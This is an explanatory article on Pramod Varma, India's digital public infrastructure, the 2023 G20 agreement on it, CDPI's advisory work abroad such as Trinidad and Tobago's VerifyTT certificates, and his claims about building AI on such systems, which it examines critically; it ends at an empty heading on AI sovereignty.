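# Pramod Varma, the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure and the case for building AI on public digital systems in the Global South

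## Who Pramod Varma is and what India took to the G20 in 2023

Pramod Varma is an Indian software architect who led the technical design of Aadhaar, the digital identity system that covers more than 1.3 billion people in India. He also designed several of the systems that work alongside it, for payments, signatures and official documents. These are examples of digital public infrastructure (DPI), shared digital systems for functions such as identity, payments and data exchange, on which both public bodies and private firms can build services. Since 2023 Varma has co-chaired the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure (CDPI), which advises other governments on building their own DPI. Much of his audience is in the Global South, a common name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

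India's government made a similar case in 2023, when it held the rotating presidency of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies. The two efforts ran in parallel and relied on some of the same evidence, including a statistic about bank accounts.

### How the systems work

A farm worker might want a bank account so that the government can pay her a subsidy directly. She goes to a local shop that acts as the bank's agent, gives her Aadhaar number, which is 12 random digits, and puts a finger on a scanner. The Aadhaar database holds her name, date of birth, gender, address and photograph, along with scans of her fingerprints and irises. The system compares the new print with the one on file and returns a yes or a no.

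To comply with rules against fraud and money laundering, the bank must also establish who she is. Through a second Aadhaar service, e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), she can use her fingerprint to authorise the bank to fetch her details and photograph from the database, so nobody needs photocopies. If the bank wants a signature, she confirms her identity with a fingerprint or a one-time code, and eSign adds a digital signature to the form. She could bring other papers instead, because India's Supreme Court has ruled that banks may not insist on Aadhaar for opening an account, although the state may require it for subsidies and benefits.

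To let people pay her, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which the National Payments Corporation of India has run since 2016, gives her account an address that looks like an email address. The payer types it into a payment app or scans a QR code that contains it. The app sends the request to UPI, which connects the two banks, and the money arrives at once. Later she applies for a job, and the employer asks for her school certificate. The school board has put a digital copy in her DigiLocker, an online store for official documents, and she shares it from there. Varma calls such a document a verifiable credential, a digitally signed certificate that anyone can check without calling the issuer.

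Each of these systems does one job within a larger service and answers requests through an API, a defined way for one program to request data or an action from another. Any firm that meets the rules can write software that sends those requests. *The design of digital financial infrastructure* (D'Silva, Filková and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes how this changed payments. Before UPI, a transfer between two Indian banks could take up to two days, and a customer of one company's wallet could not pay a customer of another's. With UPI, a person can manage an account at one bank from inside another bank's app. Private firms such as Paytm and PhonePe can offer payments to customers of every member bank, though they must connect through a regulated provider. Engineers call this interoperability, the ability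 of systems run by different organisations to work together through common standards.

On Microsoft's *Digital Identity 02*, a 2023 podcast episode, Varma argued that governments should build these systems because companies want to keep their customers and so have no reason to make their own systems interoperable. He also contrasted DPI with ordinary digitisation, in which a ministry decides that it knows the answer to, say, agriculture, hires a vendor and buys one large system. He objected that the ministry does not know what farmers will need in a few years. He said it should build small parts that many others can use and leave the finished services to the market and civil society. He wrote "If it can't be reused by others, it's not DPI!" in *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) Thinking*, a set of slides he prepared for the World Bank in September 2023.

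### Varma's career to 2023

Varma has a doctorate in computer science and spent his early career in business software. According to Stackforce's *Pramod Varma*, a recruitment directory entry, he worked at Infosys from 1994, co-founded the software company Yantra in 1997 and moved to Sterling Commerce in 2005. In 2009 he joined the founding team of the Unique Identification Authority of India, the agency that runs Aadhaar, according to the World Government Summit's *Pramod Varma*, a 2019 speaker biography. The directory gives 2022 as the year he left the agency. During those years he was also architect of eSign, DigiLocker and UPI, and from 2015 he was chief technology officer of EkStep, an education non-profit. IIIT Bangalore, the university that houses CDPI, adds India's digital health and vaccination systems to the list, and the Computer History Museum's *Pramod Varma* adds the country's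 indirect tax system.

Varma said on the Microsoft podcast that the agency had about 150 staff, 20 of them in technology, and enrolled a billion people in six and a half years. It did this by paying outside partners 40 rupees, about half a dollar, for each number they generated, and by asking for very little information. Varma said that collecting so little data also helped Aadhaar survive a long Supreme Court case over privacy and surveillance, which he counts as a success. D'Silva and colleagues admire the system but reported data breaches and critics' fears that a single identification number could harm privacy.

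### What the G20 agreed

India's presidency put DPI on the agenda of governments that had rarely used the term. On 19 August 2023 the G20's digital economy ministers met in Bengaluru and agreed on a description of it. Chaudhuri (2023), in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure*, noted that few had thought a consensus possible seven months earlier. All members accepted the text on DPI, though Russia and China would not endorse a paragraph on the war in Ukraine at the same meeting. In *The G20 Gathers*, the German Marshall Fund called the agreement a signature initiative of the Indian presidency that gave prominence to the India Stack, as India's own systems are collectively known. The United Nations Development Programme reported in *G20 Digital Ministers Recognize Digital Public Infrastructure as an Accelerator* (2023) that it had worked as India's "knowledge partner"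 on the subject. A DPI playbook for other countries was also launched at the meeting.

In the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023), the ministers described DPI as "a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable". They added that these systems can be built on open standards and that they deliver equitable access to public or private services "at societal scale". Under their definition, laws and rules govern the systems to promote development, inclusion, innovation, trust and competition, and to respect human rights. Their basic examples were digital identity, digital payments and data sharing with consent.

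The ministers' wording is looser than Varma's. They made open standards optional, whereas Varma's slides list them as a founding principle and include a request for decentralised systems that leave data where it was first collected. The ministers added that DPI is "an evolving concept" which countries may adapt and call by another name. A government with a closed, centralised identity database could probably sign up to this without changing anything, which may help to explain why all the ministers agreed to it.

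The practical commitments were also light. Ministers welcomed a voluntary framework for designing and governing DPI, and India's plan for an online repository of countries' systems. They only noted India's proposal for a One Future Alliance to coordinate help for poorer countries. They also warned that DPI without safeguards, steady funding and technical assistance could lead to data breaches and improper access to personal data. The G20's leaders recognised the use of DPI for financial inclusion in their New Delhi declaration, and Brazil's presidency reaffirmed its value the following year, according to T20 South Africa, part of the G20's network of think tanks.

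### The 47-year claim

Varma's slides for the World Bank opened with results. Brazil launched Pix, its instant payment system, in 2020, and two years later 80% of adults were using it. DigiLocker held 5.6 billion documents for more than 175 million people. (ITU's *Pramod Varma*, a later biography, gives 250 million users.) Varma credited Aadhaar and e-KYC with raising the share of Indians in the banking system from under 20% in 2008 to 80% nine years later. He cited BIS for the estimate that this would otherwise have taken 47 years.

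The number comes from D'Silva and colleagues. Its route from their paper to the slides matters, because the meaning changed on the way.

They used the World Bank's first Global Findex, a survey of account ownership, to plot the share of adults with an account in 2011 against GDP per person in 121 countries. The line they fitted rose from 30% of adults at $5,000 a head to almost 80% at $20,000. There was no survey figure for India in 2008, so they assumed that India was on the line. They calculated that if India's GDP per person then grew as the International Monetary Fund had projected in April 2008, 80% of Indian adults would have an account by 2055, 47 years after 2008.

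The 47 years is in effect a forecast of how long India would have needed to grow to an income of roughly $20,000 a head. The calculation doesn't include any identity or payment system. D'Silva and colleagues called it a "rough estimate" of what would have happened "had India solely relied on traditional growth processes". The paper carried the usual notice that its views were not necessarily those of the BIS. They also acknowledged that it grew out of a conversation in the office of Nandan Nilekani, Aadhaar's founding chairman, and that they worked closely with iSPIRT, a software industry group involved in the India Stack.

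The Global Partnership for Financial Inclusion's *G20 Policy Recommendations for Advancing Financial Inclusion and Productivity Gains* (2023), which World Bank staff drafted with guidance from India's finance ministry and central bank, put the claim more strongly. It cited the BIS paper to say that India's progress could have taken "up to 47 years without DPIs". Queen Máxima of the Netherlands, the partnership's honorary patron, wrote in the foreword that India had reached 80% in just six years. But "without economic growth beyond the forecast" and "without DPI" are different comparisons, because many things besides DPI can make a country's progress differ from what its economic growth would predict.

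The line is also a weak guide to the future. It compares rich and poor countries in one year, and a poor country need not follow the same path as it grows. The calculation also extends a medium-term growth projection over almost five decades. Account ownership has risen quickly in places with other models. In sub-Saharan Africa, where most countries are poorer than India, it rose from 49% of adults in 2021 to 58% in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025). The region has the world's highest use of mobile money, accounts that people hold through their phones.

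Varma's starting point is doubtful as well. He said on the podcast that fewer than 17% of people had bank accounts in 2009. D'Silva and colleagues worked backwards from a 2011 survey, which found 35%, and estimated 27% for 2008. If Varma's figure were right, account ownership would have doubled in two years, before e-KYC existed. The table lists their figures alongside the dates of the main systems and policies.

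| Year | Adults with a bank account | Gap between men and women | New since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 27% (estimate) | no survey | – |
| 2011 | 35% | 17 points | Aadhaar (2010) |
| 2014 | 53% | 20 points | e-KYC (2012), direct benefit transfers (2013), Jan Dhan account drive (August 2014) |
| 2017 | 80% | 6 points | UPI (2016) |

UPI arrived too late to explain much of the rise in account ownership. The main rival explanation is Pradhan Mantri Jan Dhan Yojana (Jan Dhan), a national campaign to give every unbanked household a basic account. The government launched it in August 2014, and about half of the rise came after that year. By December 2019 banks had opened almost 380 million of these accounts. The gap between men and women, which had widened slightly up to 2014, shrank to 6 percentage points during the campaign's first three years. When a state tells its banks to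 open accounts for everyone and sends subsidies to those accounts, ownership is likely to jump with or without a new identity system.

Varma has a reasonable argument that account ownership would not have risen as far without digital public infrastructure (DPI), and it does not depend on the 47-year figure. A bank loses money on a customer with a $5 balance if checking her papers costs more than that. D'Silva and colleagues cited one estimate that e-KYC could cut the cost of those checks from $15 to about $0.07 per customer, and reported that a large bank had cut the time to take on a retail customer from six days to an hour. People could also use Aadhaar to open Jan Dhan accounts, so the campaign and the identity system were never really separate. India's government presents them as one policy, the "JAM trinity" of Jan Dhan, Aadhaar and mobile phones. The Global Partnership for Financial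 Inclusion called DPI's role "undoubtable" but also described other policies as critical, including national efforts to expand account ownership.

Aadhaar very likely made the campaign cheaper and faster, but the BIS calculation doesn't show how much of the rise would have happened with paper forms. Estimating that would require something like a comparison between otherwise similar places that got Aadhaar earlier and later, which D'Silva and colleagues did not attempt.

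### Accounts that nobody uses

Account ownership also doesn't show whether people use their accounts. Findex counts an account as inactive if the owner has made no deposit, withdrawal or digital payment in the past year. In 2021, 35% of Indian account holders had inactive accounts, seven times the average for other developing economies, according to Rediff's *35% Bank Account Holders Had Inactive Accounts* (2025). The article reported that the World Bank saw Jan Dhan as a likely reason. FinDev Gateway's *Account Inactivity in India* (2023) questioned this explanation because only 17% of Jan Dhan accounts were officially dormant. But the official measure requires two years without a transaction, so it should give a lower number than Findex, which requires only one.

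By 2024 the share of adults with an account had risen to about 89%, though the World Bank estimated that some 118 million still had none. The inactive share of account holders had fallen to 16%, compared with 4% in other low- and middle-income economies, according to Outlook Money's *Indian women still struggle to use financial services, says World Bank report*. The World Bank found that the share of Indian women with inactive accounts fell from a third to 18%, while the share receiving digital payments from the government rose from 13% to 24%. This suggests that people use an account when money comes into it, though the only evidence here is that the two changes happened over the same period.

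The official share of Jan Dhan accounts that are inoperative fell at public-sector banks from 39.6% in March 2017, the year of Varma's 80% figure, to 20.9% in November 2024, according to Editorji's *Pradhan Mantri Jan Dhan Yojana* (2024). Across all banks, the share has lately risen, from 23% in July 2025, according to Rediff's *23% of PM Jan Dhan accounts inoperative* (2025), to 26% on 12 August 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Every fourth PM Jan Dhan account inoperative* (2026) cites a finance ministry reply showing that 153.7 million of 590.4 million accounts were inoperative on that date and 57.2 million had a zero balance.

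UPI has a much stronger record of use. Varma's slides give a figure of 10 billion transactions a month in 2023. *Financial Inclusion in India* (2026), a government factsheet from the Press Information Bureau, reports 23.66 billion in July 2026, across 741 banks. But these are counts of payments, and a few hundred million frequent users could account for them even while a quarter of Jan Dhan accounts sit idle.

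## How CDPI has helped other governments build digital systems since 2023

The G20 agreement of 2023 gave governments a common description of DPI but very little help in building it. CDPI offers that help for free. It began the same year, according to Impactpool's recruitment profile *CDPI*. Its team advises ministries on what to build first and how the parts should connect, and has worked with dozens of governments. Its best-documented project is a system for digital degree certificates in Trinidad and Tobago.

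### Who runs CDPI and who pays for it

The Gates Foundation and Co-Develop, a non-profit fund for DPI projects, pay for CDPI's work. CDPI's website lists four executive board members. Three are from these two funders, including Co-Develop's chief executive, C. V. Madhukar, and the fourth is the director of IIIT Bangalore, which hosts CDPI.

In April 2026, CDPI's website still listed Varma as co-chair with Professor S. Rajagopalan. Some of the staff have also built government systems, as Daniel Abadie, the head of technology, did in Argentina.

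CDPI calls itself "vendor and product neutral" and says it has no political alignment. It supports both proprietary and open-source software, and it charges no fee however long the work lasts. Lina Hadboun works on its projects in French-speaking Africa and the Caribbean. According to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-09-16* (2025), she told a group at W3C, the web standards body, that governments trust CDPI more because they don't pay it and it doesn't pay them. An adviser who earns nothing from a sale has less reason to push a bad product, but may still favour the software it knows best.

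### The problem of foreign infrastructure

In December 2023 Varma spoke at the Global Technology Summit in New Delhi, an annual conference that the think tank Carnegie India hosts with India's foreign ministry. The agenda in Carnegie Endowment's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023) lists him as giving a talk called "DPI Design and Deployment Choices" and then joining a panel on how countries adopt DPI.

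Sopnendu Mohanty, chief fintech officer at Singapore's central bank, said on that panel that "it is hard for a government to adopt infrastructure from another country," according to ThePrint's *Concerns about sovereignty, security dominate conversation on digital public infra*. Politicians and officials would want to know what each component was and what risks it posed to their country's sovereignty. Shalini Kapoor of Amazon replied that engineers could design for sovereignty, for example by using encryption keys to protect a country's data. Rohini Srivathsa of Microsoft said that cloud technology was giving users better control. Both companies sell cloud services to governments, so they have an interest in this answer. Jonathan Marskell of the World Bank warned that going "all digital too quickly" would leave out a lot of people.

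Mohanty's problem is less serious when a government copies open-source code and runs it on its own servers, because the foreign programmers who wrote the code can't switch it off. But the government still needs people who understand the code well enough to fix it, and a small country may have to hire them from abroad.

Varma had co-written a proposal to package DPI so that countries could install it quickly. His co-authors were the lawyer Rahul Matthan, Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India, and Madhukar, whose fund would later pay for some of the work. They presented a version at the summit to experts from 25 countries, and when Carnegie India (2024) published the paper in February, they reported enough enthusiasm to justify going further. Three of the four had helped to build India's systems and were already advising other governments.

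### CDPI's method and the "+1" approach

CDPI works with a country in three stages, called discover, design and deploy in its *Accelerating DPI execution for 25+ countries*. In the first stage, its staff train officials and help them choose a problem to solve. In the second, they draw up a blueprint of the software components and their connections, and help the government line up people and money. Deployment starts with a proof of concept or a small first phase, which the government can extend if it works. Some governments want only part of this. Hadboun said South Africa and Mexico asked for national plans, while other clients want to know whether to choose an open-source product or a private one.

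Much of CDPI's advice is to keep what a country already has and add one small shared component, which it calls the "+1" approach. CDPI's *Inputs for designing a DPI informed digital transformation strategy* gives the example of a printed identity card. A bank clerk normally has to judge by eye whether such a card is genuine. If the government adds a QR code containing the holder's details and a digital signature, an app can check the signature and detect a forgery. The country keeps its existing card and database.

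A signed code shows that the card is real, but a thief could still present someone else's card. To prevent that, the government needs another component that checks the person, such as a one-time code sent to the owner's phone.

### DPI in a package

The proposal in the Carnegie India paper became "DPI as a packaged solution", or DaaS, which CDPI unveiled in April 2024. It addresses procurement delays. Hadboun said governments can spend two years on procurement before they start building, and that politicians facing elections want something they can show sooner.

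The software in a package is a digital public good, a term for open-source software, open data and open standards that any country may reuse. According to CDPI's *DaaS in a nutshell*, free software shortens the time it takes to build a system but does little to shorten deployment. CDPI therefore adds suppliers it has already vetted and trained, technical specifications, standard legal agreements, guides to running the programme, and access to funding. Co-Develop, the World Bank and VélezReyes+ have paid for deployments.

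CDPI started with three products. One turns paper certificates into verifiable credentials. Another adds a way to check that the person using an ID is its owner, for instance with a PIN or fingerprint. The third links benefit recipients' ID numbers to their bank accounts, so that a ministry knows where to send the money.

CDPI's *A 3-step process from idea to implementation!* sets out the steps a country follows. First, officials look at the available products and choose a use for one. They then talk to CDPI, the software's makers and the suppliers, and procure the package. Finally, a trained supplier helps them configure it for their own systems.

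CDPI's estimates of how long this takes range from six weeks to six months. Its *FAQs on DaaS* gives the "hypothesis" that a package cuts the time to a first phase from as much as 24 months to six. In 2024 CDPI was aiming for three to six months, according to Biometric Update's *DPI gets cloud service launch, UN working groups*. Kamya Chandra, a co-founder of CDPI, has since said that governments can do it in as little as six weeks. These figures may be measured from different starting points, since six weeks is hardly long enough for a normal public tender.

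### Digital certificates in Trinidad and Tobago

Trinidad and Tobago was the first country to adopt a package, in early 2025. Its governments had discussed a national digital identity for about 15 years without delivering one, so the project, VerifyTT, started with degree certificates, which are less contentious.

A graduate applying for a job used to ask the registrar for a transcript, wait weeks, pay for certified copies and send them by courier. With VerifyTT, her university creates a digital certificate and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the university holds. She stores the certificate in an app on her phone and can attach it to an application on EmployTT, the national job site. The employer's software finds the university's matching public key in a shared registry and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the certificate. The software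 also checks whether the university has revoked the degree. According to Biometric Update's *Putting digital trust first*, the employer can verify the certificate without contacting the university.

The state technology company iGovTT ran the project, Co-Develop funded it, CDPI coordinated it and Deloitte was the supplier. The software, Inji, comes from MOSIP, an open-source identity project that began at IIIT Bangalore. Inji may well have been the best choice, because the government can inspect the code and run it on its own servers. But CDPI also came out of IIIT Bangalore, and Co-Develop has two seats on CDPI's board, so it is difficult for an outsider to confirm that CDPI was neutral.

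The government had pledged a national system within six months, according to Biometric Update's *Trinidad and Tobago launches digital credentials platform in DPI push*. The system launched on 22 April 2026 with eight institutions taking part, more than a year after the project began, according to Thian's *Trinidad and Tobago flips the DPI script by starting with credentials launch*. An election in April 2025 brought in a new government, which may explain some of the delay. This was the only full test of the six-month hypothesis with a public timetable, and it took more than twice as long as pledged.

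It is also unclear how many people use the system. CDPI's *Trinidad and Tobago Launches VerifyTT* (2026) put its reach at "tens of thousands of graduates", which could mean everyone eligible for a certificate. Hadboun said in September 2025 that the government wanted a million users by the following year, in a country of about 1.4 million people. Neither the government nor CDPI appears to have published the number of certificates issued or checked. A government white paper proposes to judge success over five years by whether digital checks become normal across sectors, and explicitly not by the volume of certificates. That is a sensible goal, but measuring progress towards it would still require counting how often employers check certificates.

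The legal position is also unsettled. Hadboun told the W3C group that the certificates already had the same legal standing as paper. Seven months later, at the launch, her colleague Manuel Aguilera was still asking ministers for a clear signal that public offices would accept them. The local outlet TechNewsTT complained in *VerifyTT lays a foundation stone for digital identity* that the legal affairs minister had spoken without mentioning legislation or oversight, and raised the question of liability for private companies that rely on the system. It also doubted that the sign-up process, which seems to depend on an email from the university, would work for people who graduated years ago.

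The government plans to add birth, marriage and death certificates, and the police certificates that many employers require. Birth certificates should be a good test of demand. In 2025 people ordered 77,527 of them online and 8,100 in person, so they already seem willing to use a website when it saves them a trip.

The government is also returning to the digital identity it had put off. On 2 December 2026, the minister responsible, Dominic Smith, described plans for TTPass, an identity people could use across government, and MyTT, a single site for more than 800 services. He said earlier digital products "were built in isolation", each with its own login, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *T&T moving to one digital port for Government services, says minister* (2026).

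### What CDPI's totals count

CDPI also supported Peru's move from a single digital ID to a system with several wallet apps, where people can use their credentials to renew licences or enter Machu Picchu. A project in Brazil uses credentials to help farmers prove their land records when they apply for credit. CDPI has advised the Dominican Republic on payments for social assistance and Cambodia on a national register of students. In another project, Malawi has tried a package for sending money to people after disasters.

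It's hard to say how many countries CDPI has helped, because the published totals measure different things. They come from two pages of CDPI's website, Hadboun's talk and Decidim's profile, *Center for Digital Public Infrastructure*.

| Countries | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25+ | Worked with CDPI on technical blueprints | CDPI's *Designing for impact. Building for scale* |
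| 8+ | "Implemented national scale DPI" with CDPI | CDPI |
| 8+ | Are building with a DaaS package | CDPI |
| About 30 | Were working with CDPI in September 2025 | W3C |
| 40+ | Had collaborated with CDPI, 12 of them on pilots | Decidim |

The number of countries with working national systems is the most important of CDPI's figures and the least supported. CDPI claims eight or more, on a page that shows seven countries and marks only Brazil and Trinidad and Tobago as "Live". The other five are marked "Engaged", including Peru, even though CDPI says elsewhere that Peruvians are using their credentials. The labels may be out of date, but readers can't use them to identify the eight countries.

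Independent evidence of CDPI's impact is scarce. Its website mentions an "Independent Stakeholder Engagement Study", but the findings don't appear to be public. Hadboun said that the small team tries to work with countries that have a high chance of succeeding, so an evaluation would also have to account for those that might have succeeded without CDPI. *Compendium of Learnings*, from the Indian economic think tank ICRIER, describes similar gaps in research on DPI in general. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) called for rigorous evaluation criteria, which might include inequality and competition as well as efficiency.

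### India's own agreements

India's government has signed DPI cooperation agreements that are separate from CDPI's totals. It had agreements with 23 countries before it hosted the AI Impact Summit in early 2026, according to IANS's *India's DPI model emerging as key pillar of digital diplomacy* (2026). By September the count was at least 24, though an agreement may not lead to a working system. On 20 August an Indian minister offered to share open-source DPI frameworks with the ten other members of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia and China.

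The two efforts overlap. Charles Bobb-Semple, acting chief executive of iGovTT, said that a partnership between the governments of Trinidad and Tobago and India had enabled the work with CDPI. Indian diplomacy seems to have helped CDPI start working there, even if CDPI itself has no political alignment.

CDPI was also a "knowledge partner" of the Global Technology Summit in April 2025, which India's foreign ministry again co-hosted. Varma does not appear on the public agenda in Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025), although Madhukar chaired a panel on private companies' role in DPI. Officials from Uganda, Nigeria, Malawi, Morocco and the Dominican Republic compared experiences with an Indian official. They still saw dependence on vendors as a problem a year after DaaS launched, and also described systems that could not exchange data, shortages of skilled staff and unreliable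 funding, according to the summit report by Carnegie India (2025). At a closed workshop that discussed DaaS, participants suggested standards that would make it easier to move between systems, and independent accreditation to build trust.

### Should India define DPI in law first?

Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, object that India is offering other countries its DPI model even though no Indian statute defines DPI or sets out the safeguards a DPI system must have. Aadhaar has its own law, but state-backed non-profit companies run UPI and several other systems. India's freedom of information law doesn't cover these companies. The company that runs UPI sets the rules for payment apps while promoting its own app, and no law treats it as a regulator.

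Their clearest example is Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to check in airline passengers. The government said passengers' data was stored on their phones and shared only with airports. In 2024, technical reporting alleged that the original app was also sending data to cloud servers associated with a private vendor. Millions of people had used the system by then, and no law had required an independent check before it launched. India's 2023 data protection act requires impact assessments and audits only from organisations the government designates, and DPI operators are not automatically designated.

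CDPI could fairly reply that it doesn't ask countries to copy India's institutions. According to CDPI's *Reusable DaaS artefacts*, all of its template documents include privacy and security measures that follow global safeguards for DPI. VerifyTT also avoids some of the risks of a central database, because graduates hold their own certificates and a university doesn't need to know which employers are checking them. Antony Muriithi of CDPI said at a webinar in July 2026 that open standards had let the state move quickly "without giving up control", according to CDPI's *Trinidad and Tobago shares the VerifyTT journey with the 50-in-5 community* (2026). A country could also protect people through general data protection law without defining DPI.

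This is a good answer on technical design but a weaker one on legal rights. A government can control the software completely and still misuse it, and a template protects nobody until a government puts it into a law or contract. At the VerifyTT launch, Aguilera told ministers that the next steps, getting more offices and companies to accept the certificates, "don't require new legislation". He may be right. But if a university revokes a degree by mistake and the graduate loses a job offer, she will need to know who must correct the record and whether anyone owes her compensation.

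## Varma's argument that AI should be built on public digital systems

Varma argues that AI will do the most for countries that already have good digital public infrastructure. He made this argument in a short keynote at the AI Impact Summit, which India's government hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Press reports of his speeches sixteen months earlier covered identity and payments and included almost nothing from him on AI.

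### How AI entered his message

In October 2024 Carnegie India and India's foreign ministry held an Innovation Dialogue in Bengaluru, an offshoot of their Global Technology Summit. More than 170 people from 19 countries discussed AI, DPI and technology partnerships, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2024* (2024). Varma spoke in the public sessions as CDPI's co-chair. ThePrint's *Haryana farmers' AI Jugalbandi, Bengaluru's Sarvam* (2024) reported that his keynote covered the history and future of DPI, and quoted him on India's digital identity and his expectation that DPI would disrupt credit, logistics and online shopping. Other speakers talked about AI, including a creator of Jugalbandi, a chatbot that answers questions about welfare schemes in Indian languages.

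AI was a small part of Varma's 2025 talk to ID4Africa, which brings together African officials who work on digital identity. In his slides, *The Future of DPI*, he complained that building separate systems for each purpose and country was too slow, "like building a new road for every new vehicle". He estimated that it would take more than 100 years. The complaint is surprising because he co-chairs CDPI, which advises governments one at a time, although its ready-made packages are an attempt to speed that up. He proposed open protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) that any country could use and that would leave people in control of their own data.

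Three of the 25 slides were about AI. Varma said AI could overcome language and productivity barriers for billions of people. He also wanted to apply "DPI thinking" to AI, through shared computing power, open data, open-source models and smaller language models built for particular uses.

The next Innovation Dialogue, in New Delhi on 11 December 2025, was an official pre-summit event and focused on AI. It's unclear whether Varma spoke, because neither Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025) nor ThePrint's *Aadhaar, UPI & beyond* (2026) mentions him or gives a full list of speakers.

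### Beckn, Finternet and Networks for Humanity

By 2025 Varma was also co-founder and chief architect of Networks for Humanity (NFH), a non-profit that develops open protocols. He leads it with Nandan Nilekani and two others, and it has labs in the United States, Switzerland, Singapore and India, according to AVPN's *Networks for Humanity*. Its two main projects are Beckn and Finternet.

Beckn is a protocol for buying and selling without a central platform. On a site like Amazon, one company controls the list of sellers, the search results and the order. Beckn splits a transaction into stages, which Carnegie India calls discovery, order and fulfilment, and different companies can handle them. A farmer who needs a truck on Friday could enter the request in one app, and the network would pass it to transport firms that use other apps. She would choose an offer and agree terms, and the firm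 would assign a driver. According to Varma's slides, Beckn had seven live networks and more than 60 projects at various stages, in about 15 countries.

Finternet is a more distant prospect. Varma envisions digital tokens that could represent any asset, such as a plot of land, so that a lender could verify who owns it and the owner could sell it or borrow against it. Deep Tech Week's *Networks for Humanity* describes Finternet as "a vision for a global financial internet". The patrons of Networks for Humanity include Agustín Carstens, who used to run the Bank for International Settlements.

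Nilekani expects people to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, to trade over open networks like Beckn. A farmer could tell an agent in her own language what she wants to sell. He called this "inclusion at a massive scale", according to Asianet Newsable.

In November 2025 Google Cloud and Beckn Labs launched Beckn Onix, free software that connects an organisation's existing systems to a Beckn network (Google Cloud, 2025). Google said the software cut the time to set up a network from four or five months to as little as 45 minutes, and that a farming network in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had engaged more than 12,800 farmers. Google also says its charitable arm funds NFH. Developers can add agents that use Google's Gemini "or any AI model of their choice", but a government with a small technical team may well keep whichever model it used first.

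### The argument in the February 2026 keynote

Varma gave a speech introducing a panel on AI and DPI on 20 February 2026. The organisers billed him as NFH's chief architect, so the speech is best read as his own view, not CDPI's. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026) contains obvious mishearings, such as "eBay bill", which is almost certainly "e-way bill", India's electronic record for goods in transit.

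He began with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. He said discussion of AI was all about whether India could build its own "sovereign LLM", when "LLM is only one part of it". He was interested in AI diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy, and thought India was unusually well placed for it.

Varma said AI needs data and programmability, which means that software can request information or trigger an action without a person in between. India's DPI offers both, because each component has an API and more than a billion people create digitally signed records as they use it. He was proudest of the tax system, which produces billions of signed, machine-readable invoices.

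This might matter, for example, to a shopkeeper who wants a loan. If her records were on paper, a lender would have to send someone to read her receipts and guess whether they were real. If she could share a year of signed invoices and digital payment records, an AI system could estimate her income in seconds, and other software could check her identity, get her signature and pay out the loan. The AI would be a small part of that service, and without the rest it would have little data and no way to act on its estimate.

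But a signature on an invoice doesn't prove that any goods were delivered. The people most in need of help also tend to have the fewest records. If someone's Jan Dhan account has been idle for two years, an AI system has almost nothing to learn from and may treat her as a bad risk for that reason.

Varma next argued that India's data protection act gives people control over this data. That control is harder to guarantee with an AI model than with a database. If the shopkeeper withdraws her consent, the lender can delete her invoices, but a model already trained on them may keep some of what it learned. The programme of Agentic AI Confluence (2026), an industry conference in Bengaluru where Varma was due to speak in September, included a session on this problem. It described the act as still moving towards enforcement. Gateway House's *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* (2026) describes India's task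 as finding new uses for such data without weakening its safeguards.

Finally, he said that entrepreneurs would spread the uses of AI, as they had with DPI. India had gone from 1,000 startups in 2016 to 100,000, he said, and could reach a million by 2035. He didn't say how much of that growth came from DPI and how much from cheaper phones or easier investment. Sunil Wadhwani, who founded an Indian non-profit that builds AI for public services, had been more cautious at the December dialogue. He said that very few AI applications had reached large numbers of people, particularly in the Global South, and that many failed because their designers had ignored how clinics, schools and government offices work.

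### Would countries do "10x or 50x" better?

Varma also predicted in the keynote that in ten years, countries that had put AI on top of DPI would have done "10x or 50x better" in economic progress and growth than countries with no such infrastructure. He called the prediction bold and did not specify a measure or baseline for it.

If a country without DPI grows by 3% a year, its economy will be 34% larger after ten years. Another country would have to grow by about 16% a year for its ten-year gain to be ten times as large, and by about 34% a year for it to be fifty times as large. China averaged roughly 10% a year in its fastest decades, which gives a ten-year gain less than five times that of the country without DPI. Other readings of the prediction require even faster growth.

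| What "better" might mean, against a country growing 3% a year | Annual growth needed for 10x | Annual growth needed for 50x |
|---|---|---|
| The gain over ten years is 10 or 50 times as big | 16% | 34% |
| Two equal economies end up 10 or 50 times apart in size | 30% | 52% |
| The growth rate itself is 10 or 50 times as high | 30% | 150% |

The choice of comparison also matters. A country growing by 4.2% a year, as many poor countries do anyway, would gain ten times as much as one growing by 0.5%. Very capable AI could push growth far above past rates, but it would probably do so in countries without DPI too, and the prediction is about the gap between the two groups.

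The prediction makes more sense if it refers to the cost or speed of particular services. For example, e-KYC has cut the cost of checking a bank customer's identity by an estimated factor of about 200. That saving would not make India's economy grow 200-fold, because identity checks are a tiny part of it. If AI and DPI together made hundreds of services ten times cheaper, the benefit could be large and still add only a percentage point or two to annual growth.

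At the same summit, Nilekani said that an AI service for farmers had taken nine months to set up in the Indian state of Maharashtra, then three months in Ethiopia and three weeks at Amul, an Indian dairy co-operative, according to Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026). The slowest and fastest of these projects were both in India, so better national DPI can't be the main reason for the difference. The teams had presumably learned from the earlier projects and reused their work. A coalition that includes Google, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, which also funds CDPI, now wants 100 such "diffusion pathways" by 2030. These could provide a proper test of Varma's claim if someone recorded how long the same service took to set up in similar countries with and without DPI.

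### What AI sovereignty means

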